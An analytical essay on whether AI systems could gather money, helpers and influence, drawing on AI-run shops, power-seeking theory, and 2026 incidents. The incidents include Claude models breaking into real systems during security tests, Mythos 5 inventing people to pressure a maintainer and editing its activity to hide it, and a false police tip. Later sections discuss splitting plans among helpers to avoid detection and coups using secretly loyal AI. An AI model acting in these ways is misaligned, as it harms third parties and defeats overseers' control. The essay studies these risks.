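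These workers were doing safe, legal jobs for a guaranteed wage. An AI that employed people to guard a building or keep a secret would need more from them, and would face a greater risk if they noticed how little it checked on them. Kindness may help such an AI, since people tend to like an employer who is generous with time off, but Luna's kindness mostly led its staff to do what they thought best.

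### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April with another agent, Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. Mona had a budget of about $21,000. Within a month it had spent more than $16,000 and made $5,700 in sales, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, citing the Associated Press.

The preparations had gone well. Mona arranged the electricity and internet, advertised for staff on LinkedIn, opened accounts with bakery wholesalers and obtained a permit for outdoor tables. The café later passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities. In San Francisco, by contrast, Luna had not obtained permits for the shop's awning and sign by September.

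Running the café day to day was harder. On some days Mona ordered too much bread. On others it ordered too late, and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that it also bought 120 eggs, although the café has no stove, and suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff warned that they would probably explode. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf in view of customers and named it the "Hall of Shame".

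Andon Labs attributes the repeated orders to the limited amount of text that Mona can take into account at once. When an old order drops out of that window, Mona loses track of it. Luna, which ran on a different company's model, lost its handbook in much the same way. An agent can finish a permit application and move on, but to run a café it has to keep track of what it ordered last week. Both agents were better at opening a business than at keeping one going, which is a serious weakness for an AI that needs to keep hold of money and helpers for years.

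The café has not recovered since. On most days in November it had fewer than ten customers, and on many days the computing cost at least as much as the café took in, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*.

### Simpler businesses and stronger models

AI does better in businesses where less can go wrong than in a shop. Before the shop, Andon Labs ran vending machines, and by August 2025 it had seven in the offices of AI and related companies, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). AI agents decided what to stock, what to charge and where to buy, and the lab's staff refilled the machines for a fee. In June 2026 Petersson said he didn't think humans could do much better than the AI running the machine at Anthropic's office. But his company has an interest in saying so, and staff at a friendly AI company are not typical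 customers.

Agents face a harder test when customers try to cheat them. In late 2025, reporters at the Wall Street Journal talked a vending agent into giving away its whole stock. Before a conference in June 2026, about 25 journalists at Fortune tried something similar on a newer agent that was buying supplies for the guests. One forged a letter from the hotel, which the agent rejected. But dozens of simultaneous requests overwhelmed it. It recorded some purchases it had not made, and then ordered everything the night before the conference.

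Newer models also make more money in simulation. In July, Claude Opus 5 earned more than any other model Andon Labs had tested on its simulated vending business, and scammers could not trick it out of money. It also lied, threatened rivals, refused refunds and formed illegal cartels, as Novak (2026) reports in *AI Will Make a Perfect CEO One Day*.

Progress was not steady, however. Claude Opus 4.6 had done exceptionally well, but Opus 4.8 did worse because Anthropic had removed training in business skills and in dealing with hostile agents. Stan says that Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while TechFeed names Opus 4.8. Either way, Luna was not using the Claude model that was best at business, so its losses are little evidence of how Opus 5 would do in the same shop. But the simulation leaves out people who walk past a shop without coming in, so good results there may not carry over to a real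 one.

Other ventures have earned very little. Andon Labs let several models run radio stations, but the models quickly ran out of money. Gemini sold one sponsorship for $45, and Grok reported sponsorships that did not exist, according to AI Directory.

The most profitable case so far came from speculation, not good management. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posts on the social network X. Someone then launched a cryptocurrency based on one of the bot's running jokes and sent the bot some of the coins. The bot promoted the coin to its followers, and its holdings were soon worth more than a million dollars. Like Nakamoto, though on a smaller scale, it became rich because strangers bought a coin. But the bot's creator, Andy Ayrey, controlled its wallet. Such luck is also hard to repeat, and most new coins soon become worthless.

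Karnofsky imagined his AIs working as software engineers and traders, and AI already does software work that people pay a lot for. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, and customers would not keep paying for coding agents that cost more than they were worth. The income from this work goes to the companies that own or rent the models. There is therefore strong evidence that AI's work has commercial value, but much less that an AI can find customers, collect the money and keep a surplus for its own use.

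More evidence should come soon from Skyfall AI, another startup. It wants to buy a small software or online retail business for up to $1 million and let its AI take over pricing, marketing, customer support and finance, with less and less human involvement (Gil, 2026, *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company*). An online business would not involve the physical work that Luna and Mona handled worst. It would also already have paying customers, so a profit would show that AI can keep a business running, but not that it can build one.

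### Hiring strangers through a website

Luna worked with the same few people for weeks, but an AI can also hire someone for a single errand through RentAHuman, a website that opened in early 2026. People list what they can do, where they are and what they charge. An AI agent can search the listings, offer a task and arrange payment through the site's software interface, without anyone filling in a form.

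A study of 303 listings in February 2026 found that 99 of them, about a third, had come through such programmatic channels. The median payment across all 303 was $25 per worker. A later analysis of 779 listings found that 72, about 9 per cent, were labelled as posted by an agent. The two analyses counted different things, so they do not show that the share is falling. Neither recorded who had decided that the job needed doing, so the first figure is not the share of jobs that AI employers offer.

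| What happens | Programmatic channel? | Agent label? | Did an AI decide to hire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A marketing firm's script posts fifty identical tasks | Yes | Possibly | No |
| A person tells an agent to find someone to photograph a building | Yes | Probably | No |
| A person poses as an AI for fun or publicity | Possibly | Yes | No |
| An agent running a business decides that it needs a photograph, and fills in the web form with a browser | No | Only if it says so | Yes |

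The real number of AI employers could therefore be far below 99 or 72, though either count could also miss some. A listing helps an AI only if someone does the job, and people posted many of the early tasks to see what would happen. The $25 median covers all kinds of clients, so it doesn't measure what an agent has to pay.

The four cases in the table look the same to the worker, who sees an account name, a task and a sum of money in each. A label helps only if the person or program that posted the task was honest, and even a correct label doesn't show whether somebody is directing the agent. A worker could ask, but a person or an AI could lie about which it is. Luna's job candidates spoke by phone with Luna, their future manager, which most people on an errand site never get to do, but Luna still didn't tell some of them that it was an AI.

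Some of the February listings sought help with fraud, impersonation or getting past security checks. Human criminals have long recruited people online for the same purposes, often by giving each person a small task that looks harmless, so the listings are not evidence that AI systems had criminal plans. But they do mean that a person or program seeking such help can find strangers who will consider the work for less than the price of a restaurant meal.

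### Teleoperated humans

The writer Jeff Kaufman expects that following an AI's instructions will become ordinary work. He calls the people who do it "teleoperated humans", by analogy with robots steered remotely. If he is right, an AI will not need a special website or workers who like odd jobs to get human help.

Using AI to direct human workers makes economic sense because AI is improving faster at office work than robots are at physical work, a point that Andon Labs also makes about its shop. People already have the dexterity for physical work. An AI using a camera in a pair of glasses could talk an untrained person through repairing a boiler. The customer would pay less than for an experienced plumber, and the worker would earn more than for unskilled work. Many people already take similar instructions from software. Ride-hailing drivers go where an app sends them, and warehouse workers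 collect items in the order shown on a screen.

This would matter for loss of control because a request from an AI stands out only if requests normally come from people. A courier who gets instructions from a program today may tell a friend about it, but if teleoperated humans were common, it would be one of thirty such jobs that day. The AI would not need the workers to be loyal or even interested, and each of them might see only a small part of what they were helping to do.

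The experience at Andon Market is a reason to doubt the comparison with a robot. The staff put up price tags against Luna's wishes, left the electrical cover where it was, and went out for snacks after it told them not to. Workers on site know things the AI does not, and they have their own ideas about what is worth doing. They would have less reason to overrule a more capable AI, and an app that docked their pay whenever they departed from its instructions would encourage them to obey. But closer control makes the job more unpleasant, so the AI might have to pay extra to fill it.

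Even a worker who obeys every instruction can do only what workers are allowed to do. Someone following instructions through an earpiece can carry a box into a building, but a person or company still has to rent the building.

### Who owns the money and signs the contracts

In the United States an AI is not a legal person, so it cannot own money, rent a shop or employ anyone. The bank card Luna uses belongs to Andon Labs, and the lab would have to answer for any mistakes Luna made in managing staff. When Luna approved a rota with seven working days in a row, which can require extra pay in California, it exposed the lab to a legal claim.

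An AI can make a contract on someone's behalf. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two programs can make a contract even if no person has looked at it. The contract binds the people or companies that use the programs. So the law lets an AI do a great deal of business, as long as the other side can sue a person or company using it.

Several states have gone further and stopped courts from granting AI legal personhood. Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI, animals and features of nature such as rivers. Utah's law forbids government bodies, including courts, to recognise an AI as a legal person. A 2025 Ohio bill would also bar AI systems from owning property and from serving as company directors or managers.

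These laws had little immediate effect, because no state treated AI as a person. They would matter if an AI, or its supporters, asked a judge for the right to keep what it had earned. They do not prevent a person from holding property and doing whatever an AI advises, which is all that the human allies Karnofsky describes would have to do. The Ohio bill would make this arrangement more awkward by keeping AI out of formal management, but a human director could still sign whatever the AI had written.

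The law professor Shawn Bayern has described a way for an AI to control property without a human ally. Someone sets up a limited liability company, writes into its rules that it must follow the AI's decisions, and then resigns as its only member. The company, which is a legal person, would go on owning property with no human owner. But many states dissolve a company that has had no members for a certain time, such as 90 days. Banks also want to know which people control an account, so the company might find it hard to pay anyone.

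An AI could use cryptocurrency without a bank account, because anyone who has the secret key to a wallet can spend what is in it, and a program can use a key as well as a person can. But the AI would not legally own the coins. If a thief or a former helper took them, the AI could not go to court, and the police would have no owner to return them to. Most landlords and electricity companies also want ordinary money and a name on the contract. An AI could pay a freelancer directly from such a wallet, perhaps for years, but it would still need a person or a company for anything that involved a lease.

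### From income to hired help

Karnofsky describes how AI could do paid work, build up a surplus, and use it to hire employees and obtain secure premises. The real cases support some of these steps much better than others.

| Step | What AI has done | What people still supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Do work worth paying for | Common in software | Ownership of the income |
| Make a profit from a business | In simulation, and perhaps with vending machines, but not in the shop or the café | The starting money, and cover for the losses |
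| Find and hire workers | Luna and Mona both did it | A legal employer and guaranteed wages |
| Direct them from day to day | In part, with many mistakes | Good sense on the spot |
| Dismiss someone who does not do the job | Only after two human prompts | The prompts, the approval and the conversation |
| Hold premises and property | Not possible in its own name | A tenant, an owner and an account holder |

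The evidence is strongest for hiring. Two agents, running on different companies' models and in two countries, found people, interviewed them and put them to work. The guaranteed wages weaken this evidence somewhat, because people knew, or soon learned, that a real company backed the job, and some might have refused if their pay had depended on Luna's sales. An experiment in which an AI paid its staff only from what it earned would test the argument better, but it would be less fair to the staff.

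Making a profit is the step most likely to change. It depends on the price of computing and on the agent's memory and business sense, and companies are working on all three because customers will pay for improvements. The shop's accounts cover only one agent in its first months, so it would be unwise to treat them as a limit on what AI can earn.

Better models will not change an AI's legal standing, so an AI more capable than Luna would still need a person or company to sign the lease. But one willing person or company is enough for any number of shops, and more companies are becoming willing. In September Andon Labs announced Pion, a platform on which owners can hand a business over to agents with access to email, phone and banking. Pion is a research preview with a waiting list, and its customers will sponsor AI-run businesses as the lab itself does.

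A sponsor can cancel the card and close the shop, so Luna's case involves no loss of control. This protection depends on how closely the sponsor watches. Andon Labs found out about the forgotten handbook because its staff study Luna as their job and read its records. An owner of fifty profitable shops run by AI managers would have less reason to read anything except the accounts.

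## Whether an AI would seek influence its operators did not intend

Luna spent money and hired people because Andon Labs had asked it to run a profitable shop. The fourth premise of the argument is that some AI would gather money, helpers or access that its operators did not want it to have. An AI could be very good at gathering these things and still have no reason to do it. People usually defend the premise by saying that almost any aim would give an AI a reason to gather them.

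### Why money and helpers suit almost any aim

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with very different purposes would share certain drives, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. Bostrom generalized the idea in 2012, arguing that many intelligent agents will probably pursue instrumental goals that raise their chances of success whatever their final goal is. Money, helpers and continued operation are such goals. An AI looking for a malaria cure and an AI selling shoes could both do more with a larger budget and people willing to help, and neither can finish if somebody switches it off.

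The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that Bostrom moves too quickly from the claim that something would help an agent to the claim that the agent will pursue it. An agent with several values may forgo something useful if getting it conflicts with its other values. Thorstad gives the example that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

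Agents can also differ in how much power they seek. Most people want a salary, few would rob a bank for more money, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Anyone who warns that AI could permanently disempower humanity has to show that AI systems would want that much power. Thorstad thinks the existing arguments do not show this.

### Carlsmith's version

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gives a more careful argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). It concerns only systems with three properties. *Advanced capability* means that they outperform the best people at tasks that bring great power in today's world. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists examples such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. *Agentic planning* means that they make and carry out plans using a model of how the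 world works. *Strategic awareness* means that this model includes what they could gain by having power over people. A chess engine plans well but lacks strategic awareness, because its model does not include the person who can unplug it.

Carlsmith's argument has six steps, and he estimated the probability of each one on the assumption that the earlier ones hold.

| Step | Carlsmith's original estimate |
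|---|---|
| By 2070 people will be able to build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% |
| They will have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems will seek power over people in ways that do great damage | 65% |
| This will grow until all of humanity has lost its power | 40% |
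| That loss will be an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

Multiplying the estimates gives about 5 per cent. Carlsmith later raised his overall figure to more than 10 per cent. A reader who thinks progress since then has settled the first two steps, but keeps the other four estimates, gets about 10 per cent.

Instrumental goals support the two middle steps. If power helps with nearly every aim, developers will struggle to find a useful aim for which it does not help, and an AI whose aims are slightly wrong will have a use for power too. Carlsmith assumes that the AI's aims guide its plans strongly enough for the usefulness of power to affect those plans. He does not assume that the AI pursues a single goal with perfect consistency, because he avoids relying on mathematical models that describe agents that way.

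### What Turner and colleagues proved

Alexander Turner and four colleagues tried to give the reasoning a mathematical basis in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They studied an agent that moves between a limited number of situations, each with its own reward. A *policy* is a rule for what to do in every situation, and it is optimal if no other rule would earn more reward. They defined the power of a situation as the most reward the agent could earn from there, averaged over the different ways rewards might be assigned to situations.

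They proved that keeping options open is usually the best choice. If one choice leads to everything another offers and more, then most possible sets of rewards favour the choice with more options. "Most" here means that if any set of rewards is shuffled among the situations in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffles favour the choice with more options as favour the other.

Suppose an AI can either let its operators switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If the value of each outcome is drawn independently from the same distribution, with no ties, each of the four is equally likely to be the best. Three of them require staying on, so staying on is better three times in four. If staying on gave the AI 99 outcomes to choose from instead of three, it would be better 99 times in 100.

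Shutdown loses in this calculation only because it is one outcome against several, not because the AI fears being switched off. The example also illustrates the definition of power. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a single outcome is worth 0.5 on average, while the best of three is worth 0.75.

The results have limits even as mathematics. An appendix to the paper proves that the choice with more power is not always more likely to be optimal, because gaining power can be a detour. The theorem also fits choices that commit the agent, and is much less useful where the agent can try something and then go back. Turner found that he had described an early version too strongly. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, he called one of the relationships he had shown "a bit tautological", though he still thought there was a good chance a general theorem existed.

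### Why critics doubt that this describes trained systems

Developers do not set an AI's values by shuffling them at random. Thorstad imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. If blackmail and murder were added to his options, most ways of shuffling his values among them would favour a crime. But he would be no more likely to commit one, because his upbringing shaped his view of all these options together.

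In the small case, suppose training reliably gives shutdown on request a value of 0.9, while the three alternatives still have random values between 0 and 1. The chance that at least one of them exceeds 0.9 is 1 − 0.9³, or 27 per cent, instead of 75 per cent. With 100 random alternatives, it is over 99.9 per cent. Training an AI to accept shutdown would therefore achieve little if the AI could reach many outcomes by staying on and training had not changed their values. If training also taught the AI to dislike whatever it could get only by resisting people, the number of such outcomes would not matter. The theorems contain no model of training, so they cannot be used to determine which of these possibilities is closer to the truth.

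Thorstad also describes a hypothetical fix called Dreamland, which replaces the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the AI can enter but never leave. If the number of options determines behaviour, most AI systems would enter Dreamland and stay there, giving developers an easy solution. If a sensible AI would instead treat these states as nearly the same, the number of options is a poor guide to behaviour. In the small case, if the three outcomes of staying on are really the same, there are only two values to compare, and the chance that staying on is better falls from three quarters to a half.

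An AI could avoid shutdown without disempowering anyone. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but do not prove it. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow argues that disempowering people might reduce an AI's options, since the AI would have fewer agents to interact with. Power in Turner and colleagues' theorems is also close to what Bales calls power-to, the ability to achieve things rather than control over others, so even an AI devoted to saving whales would want it.

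A less formal argument is that developers will give AI the wrong aims by accident. One experimental agent, rewarded for leaving few tomatoes that looked dry, learned to put a bucket over its head so that it could not see any. Thorstad accepts that such errors happen but points out that many of the examples come from very simple systems, and that language models understand what people mean much better. He told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

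### How defenders can answer

Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theorems about optimal policies to nearly optimal ones, which matters because no real system is optimal. In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar extended the mathematics to cover training. They assumed that a trained agent ends up with some goal consistent with the rewards it received, and showed that it will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation where it can. Their result addresses the objection that the theorems ignore training, but only for an agent whose goal is more or less a random pick from those that fit its rewards. Thorstad challenges that assumption with his example of the old lady.

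A better answer to Thorstad is that the fourth premise requires much less than the claim he disputes, which is that a wide range of intelligent agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. The premise requires only that some AI gathers influence against its operators' wishes, and companies will train many models and run millions of copies. But with a weaker fourth premise, the argument depends more on the others. If power-seeking models are rare, AI systems on people's side will outnumber them, which was Karnofsky's reason for hope.

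The conversation with GPT-4o is the weakest part of the criticism. It tested whether a model could recognise a terrible plan when a philosopher described one, but a model might pass that test and still behave badly after twenty hours of work on a difficult task. In 2023 *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* found no public example of misaligned power-seeking, so there was little behaviour to compare with what models said, though there has been more since July 2026.

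### Claude models in real systems

In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations during security tests. By September it had found a fourth case. In each test, a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that released versions have.

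In July Anthropic thought these cases were closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet they could see was simulated. In September, after a longer investigation, it withdrew that explanation and blamed two faults in the models. One was *biased reasoning*, interpreting the evidence in whatever way let them continue. The other was *recklessness*, a readiness to do harm to finish the task.

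The company was most worried about Claude Mythos 5, which published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, and then entered a real company's database. Its investigators reran the episode from different points, changing the evidence the model saw. Stronger hints that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the proof was unmistakable. Separate copies that saw the same evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise that a system was real.

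The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 realised that it was attacking a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. An unreleased research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, stopped once it understood that its target was real, but carried on in most of the reruns. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying to abandon the task and finding no way to do so.

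While working to publish the software, Mythos 5 needed a phone number and tried to get money to buy one. When that failed, it found a free method that didn't require a number and continued the exercise. This is a small, real example of Omohundro and Bostrom's argument. Nobody had given the model a goal of getting money, but it tried to get some because money was useful for its task. It sought only enough to buy a phone number, which fits Thorstad's view that wanting some of a useful thing is far from wanting all of it.

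In the four cases, Anthropic found no sign that a model had goals beyond its task, worked with other agents or tried to hide what it had done. It later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, though the models in most of those transcripts probably had no internet access to misuse.

### An agent that tried to win over a stranger

A separate incident at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) bears more directly on influence over people. AISI had deliberately given agents internet access for a security exercise, which it ran 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in ten runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's volunteer maintainer to approve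 the code, but the maintainer refused.

The agent also did two things that Anthropic had not found in its own four cases: it edited its earlier activity to look harmless when someone challenged the code in public, and it left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same exercise. Later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

UK AISI attributes all of this behaviour to the task. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and in some runs an error in the instructions led it to believe that no permitted solution existed. But it behaved the same way in some runs where it had everything it needed. AISI has found no real-world harm, and says it cannot be sure when the agent knew that the people were real.

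The behaviour varied widely between models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 acted outside its task in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent). The six other models together did so in one of 79 runs. In Anthropic's simulated version of an exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. If usefulness alone determined what an AI sought, newer models should not have improved. The improvement suggests that training matters a great deal, as Thorstad says it should, though 30 per cent is still high.

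The investigation also undermines his conversation with GPT-4o as evidence, because a model can evidently give the right moral answer and still act against it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise and found that Mythos 5 often attacked even when it would say, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar but less pronounced results in models from other companies.

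### The false tip in Philadelphia

Most AI agents do routine work, such as filling in forms and fetching information, and unintended actions occur there too. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 9 October 2026) reports that Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a fee or a pass, and got around limits on its own browsing tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than the security incidents and describes their effects as minimal.

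The best-known case began on 18 July, when Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the tip form, indicating that it might have information about a killing, as Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days later.

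A false tip brings an AI no money, followers or access, so it is poor evidence that the AI wants influence. It is better evidence that a model can affect a public institution without anyone intending it, and that its developer may take more than two months to find out and tell the people concerned. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

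Anthropic calls most of the October behaviours "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it should stop. The company is changing Claude's training to make this less common.

### From a reckless worker to unwanted influence

Anthropic describes the models in its four security cases as recklessly pursuing an assigned task, which is different from wanting power for its own sake. The evidence so far fits that description. Reckless pursuit may still be dangerous, because how much influence such an AI seeks depends on what someone has asked it to do.

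A security exercise ends when the model finds the hidden data, and stolen access is of no use after that. An instruction to run a profitable shop has no end point, and more money, cheaper staff and friendlier officials would always help with it. If Luna had been as reckless as Mythos 5, it might have treated a limit on its bank card or an unhelpful inspector as an obstacle to get around. It might also have resisted an owner who wanted to close the shop, even if it did not value its own survival, because closing would end the profits it had been told to make.

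Influence can also outlast the task that led to it. The accounts at AISI were useful to agents that had not helped create them. An AI-run business could similarly leave its successors with contacts, passwords and people who owed it favours, even though no operator had decided to build these up.

An AI that is reckless in pursuing its assigned task is probably less dangerous than an equally capable one that deliberately seeks power. It has no reason to save resources for later or pass up a small gain today to avoid suspicion, so people should catch it more often. This advantage is smaller on long tasks, because an AI with a five-year goal has the same reason to be patient as one that wants power.

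### What would reveal a desire for power

Researchers could separate the two by changing how useful power is to the task and watching whether the model's behaviour changes with it.

| Situation | A reckless worker | An AI that wants power for its own sake |
|---|---|---|
| The task is over and the model still has money or access | Leaves them unused | Tries to keep or increase them |
| More access would not help with the task | Does not look for it | Looks for it anyway |
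| More access would make the task go worse | Turns it down | Sometimes accepts the worse result |
| The model gets an unrelated task | Seeks whatever the new task needs | Seeks the same things as before |

If a model took forbidden access in 30 per cent of runs where access helped with its assigned task, and in almost none where it did not, recklessness would explain the result well. If the rate stayed near 30 per cent in both kinds of run, the task could not be the reason. That second result would not show whether the model valued power in itself or wanted it for some other hidden aim, but the model's operators would have cause for alarm either way.

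Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes models that go beyond their assigned tasks and follow a motivation of their own against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model, shaping an evaluation or steering a human colleague. Protecting another model is not the same as gaining power. If such acts consistently left AI systems with more access across many unrelated jobs, that would be much stronger evidence that AI seeks unintended influence than any of the incidents of 2026.

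Any such test must account for models that think they are being tested. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even then, since the models often gave invalid reasons for believing that nobody real was involved. Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because a model that wanted power and suspected a test could return the money, as the patient AI that Karnofsky imagines would.

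## Whether people would notice, refuse to help and take control back

The fifth premise of the argument is that people would not stop a power-seeking AI in time. Sometimes one person is enough to stop it. When Mythos 5 made up several people to pressure a software volunteer into approving harmful code, the volunteer refused. An old line of political theory holds that all rulers depend on people's cooperation, and so would an AI that needs people to act for it.

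### Power that rests on cooperation

Around 1548 the Frenchman Étienne de La Boétie asked why a million people would obey one man who had only two eyes and two hands. His *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* (English translation, 1942) answers that a tyrant gets his power from his subjects, who spy for him, fight for him and pay him. "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed," he wrote, arguing that the tyrant would fall without their help even if nobody attacked him.

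The philosopher Hannah Arendt (1969) made a similar argument four centuries later in *On Violence*. She uses "power" to mean people's ability to act together, and contrasts it with violence, which relies on weapons. Governments nearly always have far more weapons than rebels do, but this helps them only while soldiers obey. She notes that in the Hungarian revolution of 1956, the weapons changed hands within hours.

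The American political scientist Gene Sharp turned the idea into a practical method. *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973) describes 198 ways to withhold cooperation and lists six things that rulers need and that people can deny them. An AI could supply only some of these six things for itself.

| What a ruler needs, on Sharp's list | Could an AI do without people for this? |
|---|---|
| Authority, meaning people's belief that they ought to obey | No |
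| People who obey and assist | For office work, by running more copies |
| Skills and knowledge | Mostly |
| Habits and attitudes that favour obedience | No, though people may get used to following software |
| Property, money, transport and communications | Only what it can steal or use without the owners noticing |
| Means of punishing disobedience | Online, perhaps, but physical force takes people or robots |

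A general refusal to help would weaken an AI on a server even more than it would weaken La Boétie's tyrant, because the AI has no hands of its own.

Refusal has limits against human rulers too. Arendt thought that Gandhi's nonviolent campaign succeeded because he faced Britain, and that against Stalin or Hitler it would have ended in massacre. La Boétie blamed obedience partly on habit. He argued that the first generation under a tyrant obeys because it is forced to, but its children obey willingly because they have known nothing else. People who grew up taking instructions from software might not think of refusing, which is one way the gradual loss of human participation could make a later takeover easier.

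### Why people might go on helping

People can stop serving a ruler or an AI only if they know they are serving it. The subjects La Boétie described knew whose taxes they were paying, but someone who does errands through a website may be unable to tell whether the client is a person or an AI. A cloud company could do more by refusing than any courier could, because it can cut off thousands of copies of an AI at once, but it first has to work out which customer to cut off.

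Others may know they work for an AI and see nothing wrong with the task. During the Second World War, tens of thousands of people worked at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the United States enriched uranium, and most learned what their work was for only after the bombing of Hiroshima. But they knew they were working for their own government in a war, which made the secrecy easier to accept.

By splitting a plan among many people, an AI could hide a small project much more easily than a large one. Suppose that three people each see enough of the plan to have a 30 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 66 per cent. If the AI divides the same work among 20 people who each have a 2 per cent chance of reporting it, the overall chance falls to 33 per cent. But if a larger project needs 60 such people, the chance is 70 per cent, which is higher than with the original three.

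Some people would knowingly help the AI. According to a summary by Freedom Circle, a libertarian website, La Boétie thought that only five or six people support a tyrant directly, but hundreds and then thousands more support those few in the hope of favours. An AI with money could build a similar chain of supporters.

An AI might also need far fewer helpers than a government does. A government depends on most of its citizens to pay taxes and obey the law, so it is in serious trouble if half of them stop. Suppose the AI needs 10,000 helpers in a country with 30 million workers. If 99.9 per cent of the workers refuse, the other 30,000 are still three times as many as it needs. Mass refusal would not stop such an AI unless the police could also find the people who went on helping.

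Robots could make even these helpers unnecessary. In a passage reproduced in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), Arendt herself wrote that only robot soldiers could end violence's dependence on human support, because they might let "one man with a push button" destroy anyone he pleased. Robots need spare parts, electricity and metal, so miners and engineers could still refuse to supply them until robots did that work too. But soldiers' refusal often decides the outcome of a revolution, so automating an army could remove an important protection long before robots can replace the miners and engineers.

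### People who seize power with AI

In Arendt's example a man commands the robots. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a few people might use AI in this way. Until now, anyone who wanted to seize a state has needed soldiers to carry out orders and officials to keep the country running, and those people can refuse. When hardliners in Moscow tried to take over the Soviet government in August 1991, their coup collapsed within three days, partly because special forces would not storm the Russian parliament. If AI could do the work of soldiers and officials, people planning a coup would not need to win them over.

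Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three conditions that would make such a coup more likely:

- *Open loyalty to a leader.* A head of state replaces officials and soldiers with AI systems that follow his orders even when the orders are illegal.
- *Secret loyalty.* Someone at an AI company trains a model to serve them while it appears to serve everyone. If that model helps to build later ones, it can pass the loyalty on, and an army might eventually buy the result.
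- *Exclusive access.* A small group has much better AI than anyone else and uses it to plan, hack or design weapons.

Some researchers recommend that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups and that outsiders inspect models for hidden loyalties. They also recommend that armies buy AI from several suppliers and that more than one group have access to the most capable systems. The aim is to preserve the check that soldiers and officials now provide because they can refuse to take part in a coup.

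An AI that can refuse orders has to judge which ones are legitimate, and it might judge wrongly. The risk is smaller if developers allow it to decline to act but not to resist correction. For example, a drone could refuse to fire on a parliament but still let its operators switch it off.

Some people consider seizure of power by humans the more pressing danger. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, lists it separately from AI takeover and argues that making AI safe to control would not solve every such problem. Perfectly obedient AI would be very useful to someone plotting a coup. A human coup does not depend on the fourth premise of the argument, that some AI would act against its operators' wishes, because human ambition is enough. The plotters would also start with bank accounts, legal names and perhaps high office, all of which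 an AI lacks.

People who plot a coup with an AI's help can be betrayed by their friends and arrested, and their lives depend on the AI doing as they ask. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* thinks a misaligned AI could easily take power for itself, because the plotters would have to trust it to seize power for them and could hardly use other people to keep it in check.

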